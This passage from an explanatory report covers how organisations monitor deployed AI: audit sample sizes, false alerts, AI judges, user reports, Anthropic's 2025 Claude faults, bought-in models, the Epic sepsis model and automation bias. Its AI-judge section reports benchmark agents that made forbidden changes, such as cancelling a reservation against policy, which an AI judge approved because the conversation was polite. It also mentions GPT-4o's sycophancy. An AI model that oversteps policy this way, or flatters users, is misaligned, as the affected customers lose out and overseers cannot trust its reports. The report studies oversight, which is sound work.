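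n = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, counting changes in either direction. The 0.84 gives the audit an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With rates of 0.02 and 0.03, n is about 3,800. If each review takes half an hour, the audit takes about 1,900 hours, or roughly a month for 12 assessors.

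Smaller changes take far more audits to detect, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the rates. Detecting a rise from 2 to 2.5 percent would take about 13,800 cases per period. Small groups are also difficult to monitor because they need as many audits as large ones. In the district with 5,000 monthly claims, detecting a rise from 2 to 3 percent would take the same 3,800 audits, about three-quarters of its claims.

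The insurer can avoid most of this work by auditing only refusals, since a paid claim can't be a wrongful refusal. If the system still refuses 10,000 claims a month, the wrongful share of refusals rises from 20 to 30 percent, and about 290 audits per period are enough to detect the change. The 200 audits a month suggested earlier for correcting the training data would detect it roughly two times in three. But auditing only refusals doesn't reveal false claims that were paid, so the insurer also needs to audit a separate sample of payments.

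### Why most alerts can be false

An audit estimates how many decisions are wrong. To find out which ones, the insurer needs an alarm that checks every claim. Even an accurate alarm produces mostly false alerts when wrong decisions are rare.

Suppose 100 of 100,000 decisions are bad in a particular way, such as refusals based on a misread invoice. The alarm detects 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the good decisions:

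| | Decisions | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Bad decisions | 100 | 90 |
| Good decisions | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,089 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alerts, or about 8 percent, are true. If the alarm detected all 100 bad decisions, that share would rise only to 9 percent. For half the alerts to be true, the insurer would have to cut the false positive rate from 1 percent to about 0.09 percent.

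Whether 8 percent is good enough depends on how much work each check takes. If the insurer picked 1,089 decisions at random, it could expect to find about one bad one, so finding 90 may justify the checking. But a clerk who finds nothing wrong in 11 of every 12 files may start closing alerts without reading them properly. Engineers at Meta silenced their data alerts for a similar reason. Naveed and colleagues found that practitioners keep reporting false and badly prioritized alerts, which suggests that adding alarms can make monitoring worse. An organization also has to decide who will read the alerts and act on them.

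### AI models as judges

A chatbot's letters and conversations have no single correct wording, and there are usually too many for people to read. Many companies therefore use a language model, called an AI judge, to rate the output. The judge can check every conversation, but its rating is another substitute for the ground truth.

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) evaluated 2,160 simulated conversations in which AI agents handled airline and retail customers' requests. One check compared the final database with the correct result, and in the other an AI judge read the transcripts. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2 percent of the time when it rated the same conversation twice, but it agreed with the database check only 56.2 percent of the time.

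Two people also labeled 120 of the conversations and confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change. In one, the agent canceled a reservation that the airline's policy did not allow it to cancel, but the conversation ended politely and the judge approved it. The judge approved 10 or all 11 of these cases, depending on the setup. A stronger model approved six. When Im gave it the policy document, it rejected all 11 but also rejected most of the correct conversations.

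A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether a change was allowed with whether the log recorded one. It used the benchmark's answer key to determine whether a change was allowed, and a live service doesn't have an answer key. Some rules are simple enough to check without one. If the insurer permits its claims system only to mark claims, any canceled policy in the log is a violation, whatever the transcript says.

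Agreement figures can also make an AI judge look better than it is. Suppose 98 percent of the insurer's letters are acceptable. A judge that approves every letter will agree with human reviewers 98 percent of the time without finding a single bad one. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In this example, observed and chance agreement are both 0.98, so kappa is zero. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) draws on about 541,000 judgments from 21 models. On one widely used test, 85 percent raw agreement with people corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. Two of the models were highly consistent from run to run but tended to favor an answer because of its position in a pair. AI judges' preference for longer answers, an older concern, had almost disappeared.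 On a test with objectively correct answers, kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88 depending on which model was the judge.

AI judges do better when they have specific criteria. *SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models follow norms of research integrity. Two AI judges and three people applied the same written rules to about 1,000 responses, and each judge matched the human majority about 91 percent of the time, with a kappa of about 0.86. *SecRespond* (2026) tests how AI agents respond to computer break-ins. AI judges scored detailed checkpoints, and their scores were within one point of a human expert's on 98 percent of them.

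Broad questions of quality are harder to judge. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three AI judges and three people rate legal reasoning. The AI judges agreed with each other more than the people did, but their scores correlated only weakly with the human average (0.16 to 0.33). The people barely agreed on one criterion, comprehensiveness, so some of the mismatch may come from unreliable human ratings. Disagreement among people can also make AI judges look better than they are. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that AI judges could appear to match or beat people when compared with pooled human labels, but people did better overall in a fair comparison.

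The insurer should therefore ask an AI judge whether a letter states the appeal deadline rather than whether the letter is good. It should also have people check a random sample of the letters the judge approved, because any faulty letters the judge missed will be among them.

### What user reports add

Users sometimes notice faults that nobody thought to measure. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes that organizations collect reports of specific bad experiences, combine them over time and act when a pattern emerges. One of its models is the US system for reporting vaccine side effects, in which an unusual number of similar reports leads to an investigation. A hospital could use the same approach for software that writes up doctors' appointments. A single wrong note may be an accident, but many reports of errors involving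 medicines taken on a schedule would point to a particular weakness in the software.

Without a formal system for reporting problems, companies depend on what spreads online. Dai and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's sycophancy was well suited to social media because it affected almost everyone and produced funny or shocking examples. A fault that affects only a few people and produces dull examples may never attract attention. The insurer's customers can't tell from a refusal letter that the software filled in the wrong date. Rao and colleagues add that people may not know they can report a problem, and that workshop participants expected only unhappy users to answer pop-up surveys.

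User reports are therefore a poor measure of how many decisions are wrong, but they can work well for detecting changes in that number. In the earlier example, only 100 of 2,000 wrongly refused customers appealed successfully. If wrongful refusals rise to 3,000 and the same share of customers appeal successfully, there will be about 150 successful appeals, far more than chance would explain. The insurer gets this signal without paying for an audit, although it may arrive months late. The insurer also has to rule out other causes of the increase, such as a simpler appeal form.

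### Three faults in Claude in 2025

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, was giving worse answers. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three overlapping faults in the infrastructure that runs the models.

| Fault | What went wrong | Began | Anthropic's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs | August 5 | Fix from September 4 |
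| Corrupted output | A wrong setting occasionally gave unsuitable tokens a high probability, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in English answers | August 25 | Rollback on September 2 |
| Dropped tokens | New code for choosing tokens exposed an older bug that sometimes discarded the most probable one | August 25 or 26 | Rollbacks from September 4 to 12 |

The first fault initially affected 0.8 percent of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one misrouted message. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some users had one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing.

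Anthropic's regular evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer could still pass. Anthropic also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations, whose results vary by chance. Noise can hide a fault of this size. Suppose a model normally solves 90 percent of test tasks and a fault halves its success on 0.8 percent of them. The average falls only to 89.6 percent, and detecting that drop would take about 110,000 tasks per period by the formula for audits.

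Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the diagnosis. They limit how and when engineers can read conversations, particularly those users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't examine the answers they needed to reproduce a fault. The three faults also caused different symptoms on different platforms, and the complaints looked like random variation. When complaints increased sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's traffic change.

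The third fault was especially hard to reproduce. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and could change depending on whether debugging tools were switched on. A temporary repair from December 2024 had hidden the fault until engineers removed the repair, believing they had fixed the underlying cause.

In response, Anthropic developed evaluations that distinguish working versions from broken ones more reliably, and committed to running quality checks continuously on the live systems. It added a test for unexpected characters and promised better tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy.

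Users were still the first to notice the next decline. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its products in March and April 2026. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster, which users disliked. A bug then made Claude forgetful by repeatedly deleting its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A new instruction to write shorter answers also reduced the quality of Claude's code. That instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of evaluations run during the investigation showed a 3 percent drop.

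These changes were in the product around the model, so better checks on the servers might not have caught them. The early reports again looked like normal variation, and Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users made the fixes possible.

### Logs, privacy and the cost of diagnosis

Finding the cause of a genuine alert was the most frequently reported challenge in the review by Naveed and colleagues, mentioned in 31 sources. Software handles much of the detection and alerting, but people still investigate mostly by hand. The review divides an AI system into five layers: data preparation, the model, any agent built on it, the computers that run it, and the business process that uses the result. None of the 94 sources covered monitoring all five, and only eight covered four.

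At the insurer, the website might store the version of the claim form, while the model's server stores the score, a settings file stores the cutoff and the mailing system stores the letter. If refusals jump one day, an investigator has to match these records for each claim. This is much easier if every system stores the same claim number and an accurate time, and if engineers keep one list of all changes, including those that seem unrelated to the model. Without such a list, the effects of a new cutoff and a new claim form introduced on the same day can be mistaken for a fault in the model.

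Detailed logs also create a privacy risk. To reproduce a refusal, the insurer needs the input exactly as the model received it, which may include a medical letter. Rao and colleagues describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. A monthly summary exposes less about each customer, but it can't show why the system refused a particular claim. Similarly, if the insurer erases its logs after 30 days and a customer appeals after 90, nobody can reconstruct the decision. One compromise is to keep full records of refusals until the appeal deadline has passed, and to let investigators open them only for a stated reason.

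Storing and checking everything also costs money, so many organizations check only a sample. If the insurer examines a random 1 percent of its decisions, it has about a 90 percent chance each month of missing a fault that affects ten claims. It can reduce this risk by checking more of the decisions that are hardest to undo, such as refusals. The insurer refuses one claim in ten, so it could examine every refusal by checking 10 percent of its decisions.

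### Evidence that monitoring works

Many monitoring tools are on sale, but there is little published evidence of how well they work in live use. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring approach or tool. Forty-five of these offered no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests on stored data or in controlled settings, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live production.

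Of the 45 sources that offered no evaluation, 42 came from outside the academic literature, mostly from the websites of monitoring tools. Of the 24 academic papers that presented an approach, only three did not evaluate it, and eight evaluated it in live production. The evidence is weakest for generative AI, where 33 of the 50 sources were tool websites. Some vendors report thousands of customers or billions of monitored outputs, but this usage doesn't show that their tools find faults.

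The published evaluations also measure detection and speed more often than the effect on users or the business. A tool might detect every shift in the insurer's data within a minute and still not reduce wrongful refusals, because the shifts were harmless or nobody found their cause.

An organization can partly make up for this by testing its own monitoring. Naveed and colleagues recommend introducing faults deliberately and measuring whether the monitoring detects them and identifies their source. The insurer could run last month's claims through a copy of its system in which an engineer has replaced some dates of damage with the first day of cover. It could then measure how long an alert takes to appear and how long an investigator who doesn't know about the change takes to find it. If no alert appears within a month, the same fault in the live system could affect a month of customers before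 anyone noticed.

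## Bought-in models and unapproved tools

An engineer can plant faults in a copy of the claims system only if the insurer has one. Many organizations instead rent AI that runs on another company's computers, and they can't read all of its settings or logs. Some AI also comes into use without the organization deciding to adopt it, when a supplier adds a feature to existing software or an employee opens a private chatbot account.

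### Who can see and change a bought-in system

Suppose the insurer buys its claims software from a specialist firm. The software sends each claim to a language model that another company developed, and the model runs in a cloud provider's data center. Contracts differ, but the four organizations typically know and control the following:

| | Training data | Usage | Changes | Failures | What it can alter |
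|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Knows most of it, publishes little | Number of requests, sometimes their text | Its own model versions | Faults that customers report | The model's parameters, and how long a version stays available |
| Cloud host | Nothing | Traffic and load | Its own machines and software | Crashes and delays, but not wrong answers | The computers and the software that runs the model |
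| Software supplier | Only what it added itself | How all its customers use the product | Its own prompts and settings, and whatever the developer announces | Faults that customers report | The prompts, the default cutoff and the choice of model |
| Insurer | Only what it supplied itself | Its own staff's use | Whatever the supplier announces | Complaints, appeals and audits | Its cutoff, its procedures and whether to keep the product |

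The insurer is the only one of the four that finds out whether a refusal was wrong, but it has the least power to fix the model. If the software starts misreading one repair firm's invoices, the insurer must report it to its supplier. The supplier can check its own prompts, but if they haven't changed, it has to ask the developer. The developer's engineers will want examples, and the best ones are real customers' invoices, which the insurer may have no right to pass on. The fault could also be in the servers, as it was when Anthropic's systems misrouted requests to Claude in 2025. Each company may truthfully say it can find nothing wrong with its own part.

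### How much UK finance relies on suppliers

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents a survey that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and published on October 26, 2026. According to DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms, and 105 of them completed the full survey. Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) gives more of the results on suppliers. "High-materiality" systems are ones that a firm itself rates as highly important.

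| Percent | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responding firms that use AI | 58 | 75 | 86 |
| AI systems that come from third parties | 17 | 33 | 39 |
| High-materiality systems that come from third parties | – | 35 | 53 |
| AI systems that firms rate as high-materiality | – | 16 | 7 |

Firms understand bought-in AI less well than their own. Seventy-seven percent of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI they had developed in-house, but only 24 percent did for third-party AI. Eighty-one percent relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. When the regulators asked what made governance difficult, 54 percent chose applying the usual model-risk rules to suppliers' models, and 49 percent chose overseeing systems that third parties provide or strongly influence. Thirty-four percent said limited transparency was a major constraint on buying AI, and 40 percent said the same of information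 security and resilience.

Controls were also less common once a system was running. DIGIT reports that 94 percent of firms that completed the full survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share periodic reviews. If a firm doesn't monitor a supplier's model, it will probably learn from its customers that the model has changed.

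Eighty percent of the same group had deployed AI agents, mostly to support human decisions. Forty-six percent had agents that could act within predefined rules, and 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy.

The survey was voluntary, as Whittaker notes in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), and firms described themselves. The regulators caution that differences in respondents and scope limit comparisons with earlier years, so some of the rise from 35 to 53 percent may come from different firms answering. The figures for third-party AI are shares of systems, not firms, and the ten firms that reported the most systems accounted for 43 percent of the total. Still, the survey is consistent with a separate FCA exercise involving about 140 firms. The regulator concluded that firms find it hard to assess whether their suppliers' use of AI fits the firms' own risk rules, according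 to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026).

Many firms also share the same suppliers. The three largest providers accounted for 79 percent of the cloud and computing relationships in the survey. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, warned that "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system." The Treasury has designated four providers (Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle) as critical, and regulators were due to start overseeing them on July 13, 2026. That oversight concerns resilience, but an insurer's software can refuse valid claims even when the cloud servers it runs on are working normally. Each firm remains responsible for checking its own suppliers.

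### What model developers disclose

A deployer that wants more than a supplier's assurance can look at what the model's developer has published. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators, each a specific disclosure, such as the main sources of licensed training data or the energy used in training. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Meta were in the middle group, which averaged 36.

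Developers revealed least about training data, computing power, how people use the models after release, and the effects of that use. They disclosed more about tests of capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, and such overlap can inflate published scores.

The average was 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023, but these scores are not strictly comparable. The index's home page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), explains that the researchers added indicators and made several others stricter. Much of the improvement in 2024 came from a new procedure in which companies submitted reports containing previously unpublished information. In 2025, the researchers gathered the information themselves for six of the 13 companies. Part of the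 decline is real, however, because some companies stopped disclosing information they had disclosed earlier.

A company can download an "open" model and run it on its own servers, which gives it control over changes to the model but not necessarily more information about it. In their transparency index, Wan and colleagues gave three of the most influential open developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, an average score of only 30. Companies that sell mainly to businesses were considerably more transparent, perhaps because their customers ask more questions. The index counts only public information, so a large bank may learn more under a confidentiality agreement than its customers or a small insurer can.

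### The Epic sepsis model

Public information can be accurate and still mislead a buyer, as US hospitals discovered with a warning system for sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs. Epic Systems supplies health record software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released a built-in model that calculated each patient's sepsis risk every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* reports that Epic had built and tested the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

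Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported an AUC of 0.63 after testing the model on more than 38,000 stays at their own hospital.

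The two teams had defined sepsis differently. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well by that standard by flagging cases that doctors have already recognized. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened. The university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports later research in which the model did no better than a coin toss when it had only data from before any treatment or medical test. The insurer's burglary model had a similar fault, because it relied on police reports that arrive after the decision.

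The alerts would have created a lot of work for the hospital's staff. Out of every 1,000 stays, about 66 involved sepsis. At the cutoff the researchers chose, the model raised an alert in about 181 stays, including only 22 of the sepsis cases, and missed the other 44. Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich reports Epic's objection that the researchers had picked a low cutoff, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had not tuned the model to the hospital first. Epic said ward doctors and nurses would use a higher cutoff and see fewer false alarms. It also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

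A higher cutoff would reduce false alarms, but it would raise the share of sepsis cases missed above two-thirds. The choice of cutoff also can't explain the low AUC, which measures how well the scores rank patients and doesn't depend on any cutoff. The 183 patients are a stronger argument, since early treatment saves lives. They made up 7 percent of the sepsis cases, and the hospital would have had to handle alerts in about 38 stays for each of them.

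Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it used a definition he considered imprecise and of little clinical use. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, so the Michigan result doesn't establish how the model performed elsewhere. At some hospitals the model was as accurate as Epic had advertised, and at others it did no better than chance. A hospital could find out how well the model worked there only by testing it on its own patients.

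Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed some of these criticisms and let each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, and the new version outperformed the old one at every site.

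Large differences between sites remained. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a cutoff of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. A hospital that used another's cutoff could therefore miss many patients or give its staff too many alerts. At those cutoffs, only 13 to 26 percent of the flagged encounters involved sepsis. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour when the patient has no blood count yet. The study excluded the 30 percent of Michigan's sepsis cases that began in that period, so the hospital's AUC of 0.82 doesn't apply to them.

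All four systems had adjusted the model before using it, so the results may not hold for a hospital that skips this step. Live alerts may also have led doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues found no jump in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived, which makes this less of a concern. They did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

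### When a supplier changes the system

Suppose the insurer tests its claims software in March and approves it. In June, the supplier switches to a newer language model because the model's developer is retiring the old one. The product's name and screens stay the same, but the insurer is no longer using the system it approved.

Such a change can affect customers even if the new model is better. Suppose it ranks claims just as well as the old one but gives slightly higher scores. If the insurer keeps its cutoff, the software may flag 13,000 claims a month instead of 10,000, even though the claims haven't changed.

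The most direct protection is version pinning, in which the software requests one exact version of the model instead of the newest. Pinning would have protected a company from a model update like the sycophantic GPT-4o, provided the developer still offered the earlier version. But pinning keeps only the model's parameters constant. A pinned version of Claude Sonnet 4 could still have run on the wrong servers in August 2025, and the declines in Claude Code in 2026 came from the product around the model. The insurer also depends on its supplier to pin the version, and every developer eventually retires some old versions.

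Pinning also delays improvements. By Epic's count, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the first version of its sepsis model in August 2025, three years after the second came out. Refusing an update can be as harmful as accepting a bad one. An organization has to compare the two versions on its own cases to decide whether to update.

Engineers call this comparison a regression test. The insurer keeps a fixed set of, say, 2,000 claims already decided by senior assessors and runs both versions on it. Suppose the old version gets 100 wrong and the new one 80. Accuracy rises from 95 to 96 percent, and the supplier could honestly advertise an improvement. But the new version may have corrected 60 of the old mistakes and made 40 new ones. At 100,000 claims a month, that would mean 2,000 wrong decisions that the old version would have gotten right. If most of the 40 involve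 tenants, the insurer has a new problem with tenants that the overall accuracy doesn't show.

The test has to allow for chance. If both versions were equally good and disagreed about 100 claims, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would still occur about one time in 20. With a language model, the insurer should also run the old version twice. If 30 of its answers change between two identical runs, the insurer can't attribute every difference between the versions to the update. The insurer also needs to add claims to the test set regularly to keep it current.

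A regression test is only useful if the insurer knows that a change is coming. A notice of "improved accuracy" doesn't show which claims will be decided differently, and a day's notice leaves no time to find out. The software can process 2,000 claims within hours, but an assessor needs more than a week to review 100 changed decisions at half an hour each. A shadow trial takes at least a month. The insurer can partly make up for missing notices by running its test set every night, because a sudden shift in the answers shows that something has changed.

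A contract can give the insurer the right to advance notice of updates, to stay on the old version for some months, to see logs, to run its own tests and to be told promptly about faults at other customers. But a small insurer has little bargaining power, and its supplier can't safely promise six months' notice if the model's developer promises only three. Compensation for a bad update goes to the insurer rather than to the families harmed when it refused their claims. The right to see logs is useless if nobody at the insurer has the time or skill to read them, which is a real possibility at firms that lack deep knowledge of the systems they buy.

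### The case for buying

Despite these problems, buying can be the safer choice. A supplier can spread the cost of specialists and tests over many customers and use a fault found at one to protect the others. It can also test on a larger scale. An insurer that can afford only 3,000 tests can't rule out a mistake that occurs 100 times a month, even if the tests find no errors. If 20 insurers each gave a shared supplier 3,000 claims they had already decided, 60,000 tests without an error would lower that limit to five a month, as long as the pooled claims resembled each insurer's own. Few hospitals could have assembled the 400,000 encounters that Epic used.

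The trade body techUK argues that UK financial firms don't need to own their technology to control it. Wraight reports that its argument rests on capability, control and choice. techUK represents technology companies, some of which would profit if banks agreed. The argument is still reasonable if the buyer has a real choice, meaning it could switch suppliers within a tolerable time. In the regulators' survey, 40 percent of respondents rated dependence on critical third parties a high or severe concern now, and 63 percent expected it to be one within one to three years.

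Building a system in-house also doesn't guarantee that anyone understands it. The 77 percent who reported deep knowledge of their own systems were rating themselves, and an in-house model may depend on one analyst who later leaves. Epic's history suggests a division of work in which the supplier builds and improves the model, and each customer tests it on its own cases and sets its own cutoff. That is cheaper than building a model, but a customer that relies only on the supplier's assurances skips its share of the work, which the supplier can't do for it.

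### AI missing from the inventory

Organizations can test, pin or monitor only the AI systems they know about, so many keep an AI inventory that records each system's purpose, supplier, version and owner. They usually add a system when they buy it or when a project team requests approval, so the inventory misses AI that arrives in other ways.

Suppose the insurer bought a document program in 2022, when the program had no AI features. A routine update in 2026 adds a button that summarizes long files. The insurer doesn't sign a new contract, so nobody reviews the feature. A clerk handling the claim of the customer who came home to a burst pipe reads the summary instead of the 40-page file. The summary leaves out the customer's statement that she doesn't know when the damage happened, and the clerk refuses the claim. An investigator would find that a person made the decision and that no AI system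 was listed for that department.

Firms in the regulators' survey may have counted their AI systems in different ways. Wraight reports that almost half of the firms listed ten or fewer. Many of these firms may be small or cautious, but others may have left out features in their office software. DIGIT reports that tools for general productivity and coding were the most common kinds of agent, and such tools are often added to programs that a firm already has. The survey also can't measure the AI that firms use without knowing it, because they could report only the systems they had found.

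Personal accounts are even harder to find. A clerk with a backlog may paste a customer's medical letter into a chatbot on a private phone and ask whether the policy covers the injury. The insurer has no record of the question, the answer or the model, and it can't delete the letter from the chatbot provider's servers. If the chatbot applies another insurer's rule and the clerk wrongly refuses the claim, the database records the refusal as the clerk's own judgment, and the claims model may later be trained on it. Senior assessors who ask a chatbot for help when they audit these files may repeat the mistakes they are supposed to find.

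Asking staff about this directly produces low numbers, because people hesitate to admit that they broke a rule. Randomized response gives them some protection. The insurer asks 400 clerks whether they have used a private AI account for work in the past month. Each clerk first tosses a coin in secret, answers "yes" after heads whatever the truth is, and answers honestly after tails. If 260 say yes, about 200 of those answers come from heads, so about 60 of the roughly 200 clerks who tossed tails have used a private account, or about 30 percent. Nobody can tell from a "yes" whether that clerk has used one. The coin tosses make the estimate less precise, so the true share could be anywhere from about 21 to 39 percent, and the method still depends on clerks trusting it.

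The insurer can also estimate how many tools its inventory misses by comparing two independent lists. Suppose its payment records show 40 AI tools, its network logs show 50, and 20 appear on both. The logs include half of the tools in the payment records, so they probably include about half of all tools, which would put the total at 100. The two lists together contain 70, so about 30 are missing. The real number missing is probably higher, because a free chatbot on a private phone appears on neither list.

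Employers reading published figures on unapproved AI use should check who paid for them and what they count. A company that sells software for detecting unapproved tools profits from alarming results, and a survey that counts anyone who has ever tried a chatbot at work will produce an alarming result. Such a survey would count an employee who once asked about the weather the same as one who pastes in medical letters every day.

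A ban may reduce unapproved use of AI tools, but it can also lead staff to use them on private phones, where the company's network logs won't show it. Clerks have less reason to use their own accounts if the insurer offers an approved tool that does the job about as well. To find AI features in software it already uses, the insurer can require suppliers to deliver new ones switched off, and ask each department which tasks software now does that people did a year ago. That question works better than asking about AI, because a clerk who clicks "summarize" may not think of the button as AI.

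## Why human review often fails to catch bad decisions

Organizations often respond to doubts about an AI system by promising human review, where a person checks its decisions before or after they take effect. UK financial firms, for example, use AI agents mostly to support human decisions. At the insurer, an assessor could approve each refusal before the letter goes out, a manager could supervise the system while it runs, or an assessor could reopen a refusal after an appeal or for an audit. Reviewers need somewhat different things in each case.

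| | Approval before a decision | Supervision during operation | Appeal or audit afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough to read the file as well as the score | Enough warning to act before more letters go out | Enough to investigate while evidence still exists |
| Independent information | The customer's own account, such as a call recording | Signals from outside the model, such as complaints | Evidence that the first decision left out |
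| Skill | Can decide the claim without the model | Can tell an unusual day from a faulty system | Can work out what went wrong |
| Authority | Can pay the claim without asking a manager | Can stop the system at once | Can reverse the decision and reopen similar ones |
| Feedback | Learns which approved refusals were wrong | Learns which interventions were justified | Learns whether the fault behind the error was fixed |

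Having a person approve each decision can prevent a wrongful refusal, but it takes someone's time for every case. One supervisor can watch the whole system but won't notice a single bad refusal, and can't keep up with an agent that acts faster than people can check. Appeals and audits allow a proper investigation, but only after the customer has gone without the money.

Reviewers can easily overlook information that is independent of what the model used. In the burst-pipe case, the form filled in a false date of damage. A reviewer who sees only the claim record will rely on that date, as the model did, and approve the refusal. The reviewer could catch the mistake by listening to the phone recording, if they have time.

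### How much time each refusal gets

Suppose the insurer has five reviewers who each work seven hours a day for 20 days a month. Together they have 700 hours, which leaves 4.2 minutes for each of the 10,000 claims the system flags for refusal. That is long enough to confirm that the name and policy number match, but not to read a 40-page file. If the number of refusals doubles and the insurer hires nobody, the time falls to 2.1 minutes. At half an hour per claim, the figure used earlier for a careful audit, the insurer would need about 36 reviewers for 10,000 refusals and 71 for 20,000.

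A common solution is to send people only the uncertain cases. Five reviewers can spend half an hour on each of 1,400 refusals a month, so the insurer could send them the 1,400 with scores closest to the cutoff. As before, 2,000 of the 10,000 refusals are wrong. Suppose 700 of those are among the uncertain cases and 1,300 are among the other 8,600. Reviewers who never made a mistake would correct all 700. Four-minute checks of every file would have to catch 35 percent of the errors to match that, so concentrating on uncertain cases may well be the better use of time. If the volume doubles, however, the reviewers must either spend only 15 minutes on each uncertain case or leave half of them unread.

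The other 1,300 wrongful refusals go out without anyone reading them, because the model wrongly gives them high scores. A high score means a claim strongly resembles past refusals, and the false date of damage produces that resemblance. The insurer could move 200 of its 1,400 reviews to a random sample of the high-scoring refusals. It would find about 30 errors there, compared with about 100 if it kept those reviews on uncertain cases. In the short term, 70 more customers a month would lose out, but the insurer might discover a fault that affects hundreds.

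Confident errors matter less when people would miss them too. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* covers 1,254 breast cancers, 26 of which received an AI system's lowest risk score. Radiologists had found only three of those 26 at screening. The other 23 were found between screenings, so sending the lowest-scoring images to radiologists would have helped few of these women. Human review would help the insurer more, because a person who listened to the phone call would notice the false date.

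### Automation bias

Even reviewers with enough time may defer to the system because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated suggestion and discount evidence against it. This bias can lead them to accept wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested this with 27 radiologists, who each read 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). For each image, the radiologists saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system, then chose one of the standard categories for how suspicious the image looked. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

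| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 percent | 19.8 percent |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 percent | 24.8 percent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 percent | 45.5 percent |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group of radiologists got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. Everyone saw a suggestion for every image, so the gap in accuracy between images with right and wrong suggestions combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) also notes that the researchers invented the suggestions, that their error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment shows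 that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but it doesn't measure how often this happens at work.

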